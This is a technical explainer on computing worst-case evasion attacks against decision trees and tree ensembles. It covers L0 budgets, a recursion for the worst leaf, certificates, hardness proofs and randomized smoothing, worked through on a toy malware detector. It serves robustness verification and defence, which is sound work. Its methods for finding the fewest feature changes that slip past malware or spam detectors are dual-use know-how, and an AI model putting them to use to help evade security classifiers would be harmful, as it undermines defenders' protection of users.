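# Worst-Case Predictions of Decision Trees When an Attacker May Change a Few Features, and How Evasion Attacks on Trees Are Computed

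## The tree, the attacker and the budget of changes

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that passes an input through a sequence of tests, each on a single feature, to an end point called a leaf, which holds the predicted score or class. Anyone who can see the tests can work out which features to alter to send an input to a different leaf. An evasion attack is a change to an input, made after training, that causes a wrong prediction. The worst-case value is the score most favourable to the attacker that any allowed change can produce. A computer can find this value exactly and quickly for one tree, but the problem is hard in a formal sense for hundreds of trees that vote or add their scores, and most of the research concerns ways around that difficulty. The subject is fairly young. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, knew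 of only one earlier paper on evading tree ensembles.

Trees are still widely used for tabular data. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 3,030 tabular datasets, and with a pretrained foundation model on 1,815 of them, and found no dominant winner. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) reports that trees are still a prominent choice in health care and finance.

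### From root to leaf

Each test compares one feature with a threshold, for example x3 ≤ 7.5. Inputs that satisfy the test take one branch and the rest take the other. A tree with a single test is called a stump. A binary feature is either 0 or 1, so every threshold strictly between them has the same effect, and training software usually picks 0.5.

A toy malware detector uses a decision tree with four binary features, x1 to x4, each recording whether an app has a certain trait. The tree outputs a score, and scores above 0.5 mean "malicious". The first test, called the root, is on x1. If x1 = 1, the tree tests x2, and the score is 0.9 if x2 = 1 and 0.6 if x2 = 0. If x1 = 0, the tree tests x3. If x3 = 1, the score is 0.7. If x3 = 0, the tree tests x4, and the score is 0.4 if x4 = 1 and 0.1 if x4 = 0.

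| Leaf score | Values that lead to it | Features left free | Inputs that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | x3, x4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | x3, x4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | x1 = 0, x3 = 1 | x2, x4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | x1 = 0, x3 = 0, x4 = 1 | x2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | x1 = 0, x3 = 0, x4 = 0 | x2 | 2 |

The attacker starts from the input (1,1,1,1), which has a score of 0.9, and wants to lower the score below 0.5. Only two of the tree's five leaves have scores that low.

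With numerical features, the conditions in the second column become intervals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compute them from the root down in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*. At the root, each feature's interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. A test x1 ≤ 5 splits only the interval for x1, with values up to 5 going to one branch and values above 5 to the other. If the first branch then tests x1 ≤ 2, the inputs that fail have 2 < x1 ≤ 5. Each leaf ends up with one interval per feature, and the inputs that lie inside all of them form the leaf box. Every possible input lies in exactly one leaf box, and the tree's output is constant on each box, so an attacker gains nothing by moving an input within its box.

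### Forests and boosted trees

Practical systems often combine tens or hundreds of trees into an ensemble. A random forest trains its trees independently and combines their predictions by voting. In the standard recipe, each tree is trained on a random resample of the training data, and the feature for each test is chosen from a random subset of about the square root of the number of features. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) uses this recipe as a baseline. Boosting builds the trees in sequence, fitting each one to reduce the error left by the earlier ones, and adds up their scores.

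One formula covers both. If every tree in a forest votes +1 or −1, the majority is the sign of the sum of the votes, just as a boosted model's class is the sign of the sum of its leaf scores:

f(x) = v1(x) + v2(x) + … + vT(x), with class +1 if f(x) > 0 and −1 otherwise,

where vt(x) is the value of the leaf that x reaches in tree t. An input lies in one leaf box of every tree at once, and the overlap of those boxes is again a box. So an ensemble, too, divides the inputs into finitely many boxes, a property that *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) contrasts with the continuous decision boundaries of neural networks. There can be a great many of these boxes, and that is where the hardness of ensembles comes from.

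### What the attacker knows and may do

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which an adversary interferes with training. In an evasion attack, the adversary modifies the inputs to a trained model, here a decision tree, without changing the model itself.

The usual analysis also assumes that the attacker knows the whole model, including every threshold and leaf score. NIST calls such attacks white-box and says that they rest on very strong assumptions, but that studying them tests a system against the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's information for the same reason. If a fully informed attacker cannot evade the tree, a less informed one cannot either. Real attackers may still fail to evade a tree that a fully informed attacker could, because they may see only the model's outputs or find that no working program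 matches the feature values they want.

The remaining limit is the budget k, the maximum number of features the attacker may change. Each of these can be set to any permitted value. Even a small budget can greatly reduce accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 trees on a spam dataset with 57 features, and it classified 96% of the test emails correctly. When an attacker could change one feature per email, accuracy fell to 58%, and with two changes it fell to 18%. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, the same kind of forest lost much less accuracy, falling from 96% to 91% with one change and 80% with two. The attacker in these experiments could set a feature to any value, which few spammers can do, so the results are better evidence of how brittle the forest is than of what a spam campaign would achieve.

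### Counting changes and measuring them

The number of features in which two inputs differ is their L0 distance, also known as the Hamming distance. Other distances measure how large the changes are. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and L-infinity keeps only the largest single change. They can rank the same two alterations in opposite orders:

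| Alteration | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature moves from 3 to 300 | 1 | 297 | 297 | 297 |
| 100 features move by 0.1 each | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Two binary features flip | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

An attacker with an L0 budget of 1 can change one feature by any amount, while an attacker with an L-infinity limit of 0.1 can change every feature, each by at most 0.1. Much of the work on trees assumes an L-infinity limit, partly because changing one feature then doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, point out that L0 is the right model when an attacker can reach only a few features.

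A robustness figure means little unless one knows which distance it refers to. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested a random forest and a boosted ensemble that detect malicious network traffic. The attacker could alter 42 of the 82 features at once, under an L-infinity limit that at most roughly doubled a typical feature. Both ensembles still caught 99.7% of the altered attacks, and an exact search for evasions confirmed their scores. Much of the contrast with the spam forest, which two changes ruined, may come from the attacker, since both studies used ordinary tree ensembles, though the data also differ.

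Most of these distinctions disappear for binary features. The change to a feature, |xi − x′i|, is either 0 or 1, so the L1 distance is the number of flips, and the L2 distance is the square root of that number, which ranks alterations in the same order. The L-infinity distance is 1 as soon as any feature changes, so a limit below 1 forbids every flip, while a limit of 1 allows all of them together, which for the toy detector means all 16 inputs. Only a count of flips gives a usable budget. Malware research also counts flips. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) describes Android apps by binary features and calls the Hamming distance, which is this count, the natural choice for them.

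### Three questions about the same attack

Write f(x) for the score of an input x, and suppose that the attacker wants it low. The worst-case value for a budget k is

V(k) = the smallest f(x′) among all inputs x′ that differ from x in at most k features.

A second question is the size of the smallest evasion, k*, which is the least number of changes that gets the score under the threshold. The third is the yes-or-no question of whether any evasion fits within a fixed budget. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study the yes-or-no version for binary features, as a way to explain a decision by the least that would have to change for a different outcome. They show that it can be answered in polynomial time for a single decision tree.

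V(k) can only fall or stay level as k grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. Answering one question therefore gives much of the answer to the others. In the toy detector, V(0) = 0.9, V(1) = 0.6, V(2) = 0.4, and V(3) and V(4) are both 0.1. V first drops below 0.5 at a budget of 2, so k* = 2, and the yes-or-no answer is "no" for budgets 0 and 1 and "yes" from 2 upwards.

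Conversely, a program that answers only yes or no can find k* by binary search, halving the range of possible budgets with each question. With 784 features, ten questions are enough. Chen and colleagues also use binary search for L-infinity, where the size of the smallest evasion can be any real number, so the search approximates it. Finding V(k) takes another step, because k* gives only the budget at which the score crosses 0.5, not how far below 0.5 the score can go. This step keeps the budget fixed and varies the threshold, testing whether the attacker can get the score under 0.5, then under 0.3, and so on. A single tree has no more possible scores than leaves, so this search is also short.

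Solvers still handle the versions differently. With a fixed budget, a solver can stop at any evasion within the budget without showing that it is the smallest, which Gerlach and colleagues call potentially much easier. On large ensembles, a solver may fail to determine even whether such an evasion exists. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes programs that return an evasion, a statement that none exists, or a timeout.

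### Attacks from above, certificates from below

Flipping x1, x3 and x4 in the toy detector gives the input (0,1,0,0), which scores 0.1, so three changes are enough and k* is at most 3. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on k*, however the attacker found it.

To prove a lower bound on k*, one has to show that no input within a given budget evades the detector. With a budget of one flip, there are four changed inputs to check. Flipping x1 gives 0.7, flipping x2 gives 0.6, and flipping x3 or x4 leaves the score at 0.9. All four scores are above 0.5, so no single change evades the detector and k* is at least 2. Such a proof is called a certificate. Flipping x1 and x3 together gives 0.4, which lowers the upper bound from 3 to 2, so k* is exactly 2.

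Wang and colleagues stress that an attack can fail even when an evasion exists, so a failed attack does not certify that an input is safe. They describe verifiers, the programs that issue such certificates, by two properties. A sound verifier never certifies an input for which an evasion exists within the budget. A complete verifier certifies every safe input. Verifiers for large ensembles often give up completeness to save time, and an input that an incomplete verifier does not certify may or may not be safe.

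### Why blind search fails

With four features, it is easy to test every possible set of changes, but the number of candidates grows very quickly with the number of features and the number of changes allowed. Kantchelian and colleagues worked with 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, which have 784 features. In one experiment they allowed changes to 28 pixels, which they considered too few to make a "2" look like a "6". If each pixel were simply black or white, there would be 306,936 ways to flip exactly two pixels, about 2.4 trillion ways to flip five, and about 2.2 × 10^51 ways to flip 28. A computer that tested a billion images per second would need about 7 × 10^34 years to test every way of flipping 28.

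Numerical features enlarge the search, because the searcher must choose new values as well as which features to change. Calzavara and colleagues note that only the thresholds matter, since moving a value between two neighbouring thresholds doesn't change the result of any test. If the ensemble uses nine different thresholds for each feature, the searcher has ten values to try per feature, one for each interval, and this multiplies the count for k features by up to 10^k.

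Nearly all of these candidates are redundant, because a tree with 1,000 leaves can give at most 1,000 different scores, however many inputs lie within the budget. The L0 distance from an input to a leaf's box is the number of features whose current value lies outside the box's interval for that feature. In the toy detector, (1,1,1,1) is at distance 0 from the leaf with score 0.9, distance 1 from the leaves with scores 0.6 and 0.7, distance 2 from the leaf with score 0.4, and distance 3 from the leaf with score 0.1. Checking these five distances replaces checking sixteen inputs, and a recursion over the subtrees can find the worst leaf without writing out the boxes.

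## Finding the worst leaf of a single tree

Every subtree of a decision tree is itself a decision tree, so a program can look for the worst leaf one test at a time. Suppose an input reaches a test on feature xi and the attacker has b changes left. If the attacker leaves xi alone, the input goes to its usual child and b changes remain. If the attacker changes xi to send the input to the other child, b − 1 changes remain. In both cases, the program then solves the same problem on the smaller tree that starts at that child.

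### The recursion

Write V(u, b) for the lowest score that the attacker can reach from node u with at most b changes. If u is a leaf, V(u, b) is the score of that leaf, whatever b is. At any other node,

V(u, b) = min{ V(same child, b), V(other child, b − 1) },

where the "same child" is the one that the original input x would take at u. If b = 0, only the first term applies. The worst-case value of the whole tree for a budget k is V(root, k).

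An input takes only one path through the tree, so the whole remaining budget goes to one child. When a tree's output is an average over random flips of the features, both branches contribute, so the recursion in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) has to divide the budget between two subtrees.

A program computes the values from the leaves upwards, finishing both children of a node before the node itself. To recover the attack as well as its score, it also stores which of the two terms was smaller for each node and budget. It then starts at the root with budget k and follows the stored choices down. Whenever a choice leads to the child that the unchanged input would not go to, the program records the feature tested at that node and lowers the budget by one. If a smaller budget gives the same score, the list of recorded features may include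 unnecessary changes, so it is better to start from the smallest budget that gives that score.

### Why the recursion is correct

The proof assumes that no path from the root to a leaf tests the same feature twice. This is not a problem for binary features, because a second test of the same feature can have only one outcome and is redundant.

We prove by induction from the leaves upwards that V(u, b) is the lowest score that any input within b changes of x can get if it enters the tree at u. This is true at a leaf. Now let u be a node that tests xi, and suppose that the claim holds for both of its children.

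No input x′ with at most b changes can score lower than the formula's value. If x′ goes to the same child as x, its score is at least V(same child, b), because the claim holds for that child. If x′ goes to the other child, then xi must be one of the changed features. Nothing below u tests xi, so if we restore xi to its original value and start the input at the other child, it still reaches the same leaf. It now has at most b − 1 changes, so its score is at least V(other child, b − 1).

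Some altered input also achieves the formula's value. For the first term, we take the lowest-scoring input for the same child with b changes. If xi is among its changes, we undo that one, which affects no test below u. The input then goes from u to the same child and gets V(same child, b). For the second term, we take the lowest-scoring input for the other child with b − 1 changes and set xi to a value that sends the input to that child. This also affects no test below u, and the total is at most b changes. The smaller of the two scores is therefore the lowest that any input can get at u within b changes, which proves the claim for u.

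The argument also holds if xi is numerical, as long as some permitted value lies on the other side of the threshold and the path does not test xi again.

### The toy detector from the bottom up

In the toy detector, the input (1,1,1,1) starts with a score of 0.9. The lowest test in the tree is on x4. The input has x4 = 1, so from this test it goes to the leaf with score 0.4, or to the leaf with score 0.1 if the attacker changes x4. The next test up is on x3. From there the input goes to a leaf with score 0.7, or to the test on x4 if the attacker changes x3. The value of the x3 test is therefore 0.7 with no changes left. With b ≥ 1 changes left, it is the smaller of 0.7 and the value of the x4 test with b − 1 changes.

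| Node | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on x4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Test on x3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Test on x2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Test on x1 (root) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

At the root, the same child is the test on x2 and the other child is the test on x3. With one change, the attacker can reach 0.6 by changing x2 or 0.7 by changing x1. With two changes, the options are 0.6 on the x2 side and V(test on x3, 1) = 0.4 on the other. With three, they are 0.6 and 0.1. The bottom row is therefore 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 for budgets 0 to 3, as before. According to the stored choices, the smallest evasion, at a budget of 2, changes x1 and x3.

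The best single change, x2, is not part of the best pair. An attacker who picked the most damaging flip at each step would start with x2 and reach a score of 0.6. Flipping x1 next would raise the score to 0.7, and flipping x3 or x4 would leave it at 0.6, so the attacker would stay above the threshold. The recursion finds the best pair because it keeps the result for every budget at every node, including the value of a branch that helps the attacker only after a second change.

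### The fewest changes that alter the class

If only the class matters, each node needs just one number. Let m(u) be the fewest changes that bring the input from node u to a leaf of a different class from the one x has now. A leaf of a different class has m = 0, and a leaf of the current class has m = ∞. At any other node,

m(u) = min{ m(same child), 1 + m(other child) }.

In the toy detector, both leaves below the test on x4 have scores under 0.5, so m = 0 there. The test on x3 has m = min{∞, 1 + 0} = 1. Both leaves below the test on x2 are malicious, so m = ∞. At the root, m = min{∞, 1 + 1} = 2, the same answer as before.

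Barceló and colleagues use this recursion to prove that the yes-or-no question is easy for a tree, because an evasion within k changes exists exactly when m(root) ≤ k. They credit the method to Shih, Choi and Darwiche, who used it for diagrams that test the features in the same order on every path. Barceló and colleagues extend it to free binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram works like a decision tree on binary features, except that several branches may lead into the same node. It is free if no path tests a feature twice. Barceló and colleagues define a decision tree as a free diagram in which no branches merge.

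Merging can save a lot of space. Consider a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its 20 binary features are 1. A decision tree for it has to test all 20 features on every path, which takes 1,048,576 leaves. The nodes of a diagram only have to distinguish an odd count so far from an even one, so the diagram needs one node for the first feature and two for each of the others. That makes 39 tests and two leaves.

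The recursion still works when an input can reach u by several routes, on which the attacker may have changed different features, because the diagram is free. If some route from the root to u tests xi, then nothing below u can test xi, because otherwise some path would test it twice. So the changes made on the way to u have no effect below it, and m(u) is the same for every route. The rest of the proof has two cases. If the closest altered input keeps its original value at the feature that u tests, it continues to the child the original input would take, and no change is needed at u. Otherwise, it continues to the other child, and one of its changes is the one at u. Each node takes one comparison once its children's values are computed, so the running time is linear in the size of the diagram.

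### Why the question is harder for neural networks

Barceló and colleagues contrast this result with one for ReLU neural networks, which are made of layers of weighted sums, each followed by the function max(0, z). For these networks, deciding whether k flips can change the class is NP-complete. This means that a proposed set of flips can be checked quickly, but a polynomial-time method for deciding whether such a set exists would also give one for thousands of other problems that have no known polynomial-time method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

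The proof turns a known hard problem into an attack on a network. In the vertex cover problem, one has a set of points with lines between some of them, and asks whether k points are enough to touch every line. Give each point a binary feature that is 1 if the point is chosen. For a triangle with corners a, b and c, the formula

(a or b) and (b or c) and (a or c)

is true exactly when the chosen corners touch all three sides. ReLU units can compute such formulas. The unit max(0, 1 − x) gives "not x", the unit max(0, x + y − 1) gives "x and y", and combinations of these give "or". When no corner is chosen, the network outputs 0. The fewest flips that make it output 1 is the size of the smallest cover, which is two for the triangle. A fast method for finding the smallest change to a network would therefore find the smallest cover of any set of points and lines.

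A decision tree can represent the same formula, but it may need a huge number of leaves. If a fast algorithm could turn every such formula into a tree of moderate size, the recursion would solve vertex cover in polynomial time. The recursion is fast relative to the size of the tree, and a tree, unlike a network, lists every possible outcome separately.

The problem is also easy for very simple networks. For a single weighted sum compared with a threshold, Barceló and colleagues rank the features by how far a flip would push the sum towards the threshold, and then flip the top k. Taking the most damaging flips first works here because the effect of one flip does not depend on the others. In the toy detector, by contrast, flipping x3 does nothing until x1 has changed.

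*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) lists the same results in an overview of the field and adds a limit to the favourable results for trees. The problem becomes NP-complete for free diagrams if the altered input must also pass a separate plausibility check, at least when that check can be any ReLU network. The difficulty comes from having to satisfy the check at the same time; the diagram itself is no harder to analyse than before.

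### Which features to change and which to protect

A minimal evasion is a set of features whose change can alter the class of x and from which no feature can be left out. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that, for binary features, a program can list all minimal evasions in polynomial time. For each leaf of another class, the program collects the features on which x conflicts with the path to that leaf. It then discards every set that contains a smaller one. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) has a similar procedure for explaining a whole path instead of a single input. In the toy detector, the leaf with score 0.4 gives the set {x1, x3} and the leaf with score 0.1 gives {x1, x3, x4}. The second set contains the first, so {x1, x3} is the only minimal evasion.

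A defender might instead want to know which features must stay fixed so that no change to the others can alter the class. In the toy detector, protecting either x1 or x3 is enough, because every evasion needs to change both. In general, the protected features must include at least one from every minimal evasion. The list of minimal evasions is short and quick to produce, but Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of features that blocks them all is NP-complete, even for a single decision tree.

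An attacker needs only one evasion, so ties between equally close inputs matter little. They matter more for explanations that must cover every closest input of another class, and Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) warn in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* that there can be exponentially many of these. But a single tree with binary features has at most as many closest inputs as leaves, because the closest input in each leaf box is the one that flips exactly the conflicting features.

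The opposite problem is to find the largest number of features that can change without changing the class. *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem, too, is solvable in polynomial time for free diagrams and NP-complete for ReLU networks. In the toy detector the answer is three, since the input (0,0,1,0) differs from (1,1,1,1) in three features and still scores 0.7. The number of changes in a failed attack doesn't measure robustness, because a detector that withstands one set of three changes can still fail against a different set of two.

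### Measuring the distance to every leaf

The second method finds the worst-case value by taking the lowest score among the leaves whose boxes are within L0 distance k of x. This gives the same result as the recursion, because both methods count one change for each feature of x that conflicts with the path to a leaf.

Chen and colleagues use this method for the L-infinity distance, and Wang and colleagues extend it to every Lp distance, including L0. At the closest point of a box, each feature that was already inside its interval keeps its value, and each of the others moves to the nearest end of its interval. No feature can move less and still get inside, so the same point is closest for all of these distances, and only the formula for computing the distance changes.

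Which leaf is closest depends on how distance is measured. Suppose an input is at (0, 0) and two leaves have the class the attacker wants. Reaching the first requires raising x1 by 3, and reaching the second requires raising both x1 and x2 by 2. The first leaf is closer in L0 (one change against two) and in L1 (3 against 4). The second is closer in L2 (about 2.83 against 3) and in L-infinity (2 against 3). *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) states that for ordinary trees the solution is the same under L1, squared L2 or any mixture of the two. That is true within a single leaf's box, but the example shows that it can fail when the search has to choose between leaves.

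Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada study counterfactual explanations, which tell someone who was refused a loan, for example, what would have changed the decision. They point out that finding such an explanation is formally the same problem as finding an adversarial example. The applicant wants a small change because it is easier to make, and the attacker wants one because it is harder to detect. This is why much of the theory of attacks on single trees comes from research on explanations.

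The count of changed features can be wrong when an input's value is exactly at a threshold. If a test sends x1 ≤ 5 to the left and x1 > 5 to the right, an input with x1 = 5 is at distance zero from the right-hand box, however the size of a change is measured, because an arbitrarily small increase is enough. Reaching the box still takes one change. Wang and colleagues' formula treats the lower end of an interval as inside the box, so it would count no change here. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) treats it as outside and adds a tiny step to the distance, which gives the right count. This error makes the tree look less robust than it is, so it can cause a valid certificate to be missed but cannot produce a false one.

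Software often represents a category, such as a person's occupation, by several binary features, one for each possible value, of which exactly one is 1. Changing the occupation flips two of these features but should count as one change, because the attacker has altered only one fact. If a program treats the features separately, it may also produce an input with two occupations or none. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada handle all the features of a category together and try each of its values in turn.

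### Running times

Calzavara and colleagues describe the leaf-box method in two steps. The first computes the boxes once for each tree, and the second compares an input with every leaf. Each step takes time proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the number of features, because every box has an interval for every feature.

A program that needs only the distances can skip most of this work. Chen and colleagues walk through the tree with a single set of intervals. At each test, the program narrows one interval, updates the distance, visits the subtree and restores the old interval. Each step takes constant time, so the total time is proportional to the number of nodes alone. Their version is for L-infinity and tracks the largest move so far, while a version for L0 counts the features outside their intervals. As printed, their algorithm starts the smallest distance found so far at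 0 instead of infinity, so it could never rise.

For a tree with 1,000 leaves, and therefore 1,999 nodes, on images of 784 pixels with a budget of 10, the approximate numbers of steps are:

| Method | Work grows with | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion V(u, b) for all budgets up to k | nodes × (k + 1) | 22,000 |
| Recursion m(u) | nodes | 2,000 |
| A stored box for every node | nodes × features | 1,600,000 |
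| One walk with a running count | nodes | 2,000 |

These numbers are all small for a computer. The walk can also abandon a branch as soon as the count exceeds k, so that it visits only the leaves within the budget. In a tree with ten tests on every path and no repeated features, only 56 of the 1,024 leaves are within two changes of any given input.

On a tree, the walk is faster than computing the table of V(u, b), and it also gives V for every budget, since the program can record the lowest score found at each distance. The recursion is faster on diagrams with merged branches, because it visits each node once, while a walk has to follow each path separately. In the example with 20 features, the diagram has 41 nodes but more than a million paths.

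Finding the worst leaf of a single tree is fast in practice. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada solved the problem exactly for ordinary trees on six datasets, under L1 and L2, and the average time per input never exceeded 140 milliseconds. They also applied the leaf-by-leaf approach to oblique trees, in which each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The regions are then no longer boxes, so each leaf requires solving a small optimization problem. Average times for these trees ranged from 2 to 810 milliseconds.

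The same experiments show that an exact method is useful even for one tree. An earlier algorithm, Feature Tweaking, was supposed to find the optimal change for a single tree. On images of handwritten digits, its changes had an average L2 distance of 1.48, compared with 0.04 for the exact method. On two datasets with many categories, Feature Tweaking reached the desired class for only 28% and 22% of the inputs. Those failures may be partly due to the rounding that Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada had to add because the algorithm handles only continuous features. The digits required no rounding, so the larger distance there shows that Feature Tweaking is not optimal for a single tree.

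### When a path tests the same feature twice

The proof assumes that no path tests the same feature twice, which can fail when features are numerical. For example, a path may test whether x1 is above 4 and later whether it is above 2. The simple recursion then gives wrong answers, and it can make the tree look more robust than it is.

Suppose the root of a tree tests whether x1 > 4. If it is, the tree returns a score of 0.9. Otherwise, it tests whether x1 > 2 and returns 0.7 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. An input with x1 = 5 scores 0.9, and the attacker wants a score below 0.5.

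| Leaf score | Box | Tests with a different outcome | Features to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | x1 > 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 < x1 ≤ 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | x1 ≤ 2 | 2 | 1 |

The recursion subtracts one change from the budget at every test whose outcome differs from the original. Reaching the leaf with score 0.1 requires a different outcome at both tests, so the recursion counts two changes for this leaf. With a budget of one, it gives min{0.9, 0.7} = 0.7 and certifies the input as safe. But setting x1 to 1 changes both outcomes, so the attacker can lower the score to 0.1 with a single change.

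The proof fails at the step that puts xi back to its original value below u. Here, putting x1 back to 5 changes the outcome of the second test, so the input no longer reaches the same leaf. The simple recursion is therefore no longer sound, in the sense used in verification, on such trees. This problem is especially likely in trees with long paths and few features, because any path with more tests than there are features must test some feature more than once.

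The method of leaf boxes has no such problem, because it counts features and not tests. The box x1 ≤ 2 has one interval, the input lies outside it, and the distance is 1. The repair for the recursion is to carry the same information down the tree, as in the walk of Chen and colleagues:

1. Start at the root with an unlimited interval for every feature and a count of zero.
2. At each test, narrow the interval of the tested feature for the branch being followed.
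3. If the original value was inside the old interval and is outside the new one, add one to the count. If it was already outside, add nothing, because the attacker has already paid for this feature.
4. If the interval no longer contains any permitted value, abandon the branch.
5. At a leaf, compare the count with the budget.

In the example, the "no" branch at the root narrows the interval to x1 ≤ 4, which excludes x1 = 5, so the count becomes 1. The second "no" narrows the interval to x1 ≤ 2 but doesn't raise the count. The attacker can therefore reach the leaf with score 0.1 by changing one feature.

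Step 4 removes the opposite error. If the second test were x1 > 6, no input could fail the first test and pass the second, but the simple recursion would still treat the leaf on that path as reachable. If that leaf had a low score, the recursion could report an evasion that does not exist.

In a tree, one can keep the table V(u, b) and note which features have already changed, because only one path leads to each node and the history is therefore known. In a diagram with merged branches, a node can have many histories, and its value may depend on which one applies. This is why Barceló and colleagues need their diagrams to be free. In one of their training methods, Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using each feature only once on any path, which they consider acceptable because there are typically more features than levels in the tree.

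### Where the maximum in "min-max" comes from

The recursion that finds the worst leaf of a decision tree either always takes the minimum or always takes the maximum, because the tree is fixed and the attacker makes every choice. Chess programs use a similar recursion, but they alternate between minimum and maximum because each player picks the move that is worst for the other.

That direction depends on what the attacker wants. To get a malicious app past the detector, the attacker lowers the score, so every step takes a minimum. To get a harmless app flagged, the attacker raises the score, so every step takes a maximum. The toy detector is more vulnerable to the second attack for some inputs. Flipping x1 alone raises the score of (0,1,0,0) from 0.1 to 0.9, while getting (1,1,1,1) below the threshold takes two flips.

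The opposing choice belongs to whoever trains the tree. Wang and colleagues write the problem as

minimize over trees F: the sum over training examples (x, y) of max L(y·F(x + δ)),

where the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget, y is the correct class, written as +1 or −1, and L is a penalty that grows as y·F falls. The largest penalty occurs where y·F is smallest, so the attacker's maximum in this formula is the same thing as the minimum in the recursion. The outer minimum is the trainer's, who chooses the tests and leaf scores before the attacker chooses the changes.

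## Trees whose output is averaged over random flips

Flipping one feature near the root of a plain tree can send the input down a different branch and move the score from one extreme to the other. Randomized smoothing makes these jumps smaller by averaging the model's output over randomly altered copies of the input. For binary inputs, each copy keeps each feature with probability α and flips it with probability β = 1 − α, independently. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, by Lee, Yuan, Chang and Jaakkola, shows how to compute the exact worst case of a smoothed tree if the tree tests each feature only once.

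The random flips only define the average, which a program can calculate for a tree without drawing any random copies. The deployed detector therefore gives the same input the same score every time. When an attacker changes the input, the average is taken over randomly flipped copies of the changed input.

### Computing the average

In the toy detector with α = 0.8, a noisy copy of (1,1,1,1) reaches the leaf with score 0.9 if neither x1 nor x2 flips, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The leaves with scores 0.6 and 0.7 each have probability 0.16, the leaf with score 0.4 has probability 0.032, and the leaf with score 0.1 has probability 0.008. The average score is 0.7976, compared with 0.9 for the plain tree.

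The same number can be computed recursively, since the average at a node is α times the average at the child the input would normally go to, plus β times the average at the other child. *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees* (2020) uses a closely related calculation, averaging a tree's output over the possible values of missing features. Most other models have no such shortcut. *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (2024) notes that exact evaluation becomes intractable as the number of features grows. For neural networks, Lee and colleagues estimate the average from 100,000 random copies of the input.

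Smoothing also limits the damage from a single flip. Suppose a node's usual child has average A and its other child has average B. Flipping the node's feature changes the node's average from αA + βB to βA + αB, a drop of (α − β)(A − B). The whole tree's average drops by this amount times the probability that a noisy copy reaches the node. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the tree tests each feature once, one flip can lower the average by at most α − β, or 0.6 in this example, whereas one flip in a plain tree can lower the score from 1 to 0.

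### Dividing the budget between subtrees

Some noisy copies take each branch of a smoothed tree, so the attacker has to decide how many changes to spend in each subtree.

Write adv[i, r] for the lowest average that the attacker can reach at node i with at most r changes. At a leaf, it is the leaf's score for every r. At any other node, it is the smaller of two minimums:

- with the node's feature unchanged, the minimum over s = 0, …, r of α·adv[same child, s] + β·adv[other child, r − s];
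- with the node's feature flipped, the minimum over s = 0, …, r − 1 of β·adv[same child, s] + α·adv[other child, r − 1 − s].

Here s is the number of changes spent below the usual child. Flipping the node's feature costs one change and swaps the weights α and β. At the root of the toy detector, with two changes to spend, there are five options:

| x1 | Changes below the x2 test | Changes below the x3 test | Lowest average |
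|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 2 | 0 | 0.6536 |
| Kept | 1 | 1 | 0.6104 |
| Kept | 0 | 2 | 0.7256 |
| Flipped | 1 | 0 | 0.6344 |
| Flipped | 0 | 1 | 0.4976 |

(In this table, "below" includes the test itself.) The best option flips x1 and spends the other change on x3, as in the plain tree. The complete calculation gives:

| Node | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on x4 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
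| Test on x3 | 0.628 | 0.412 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| Test on x2 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Test on x1 (root) | 0.7976 | 0.6536 | 0.4976 | 0.3824 | 0.3464 |
| Plain tree, for comparison | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

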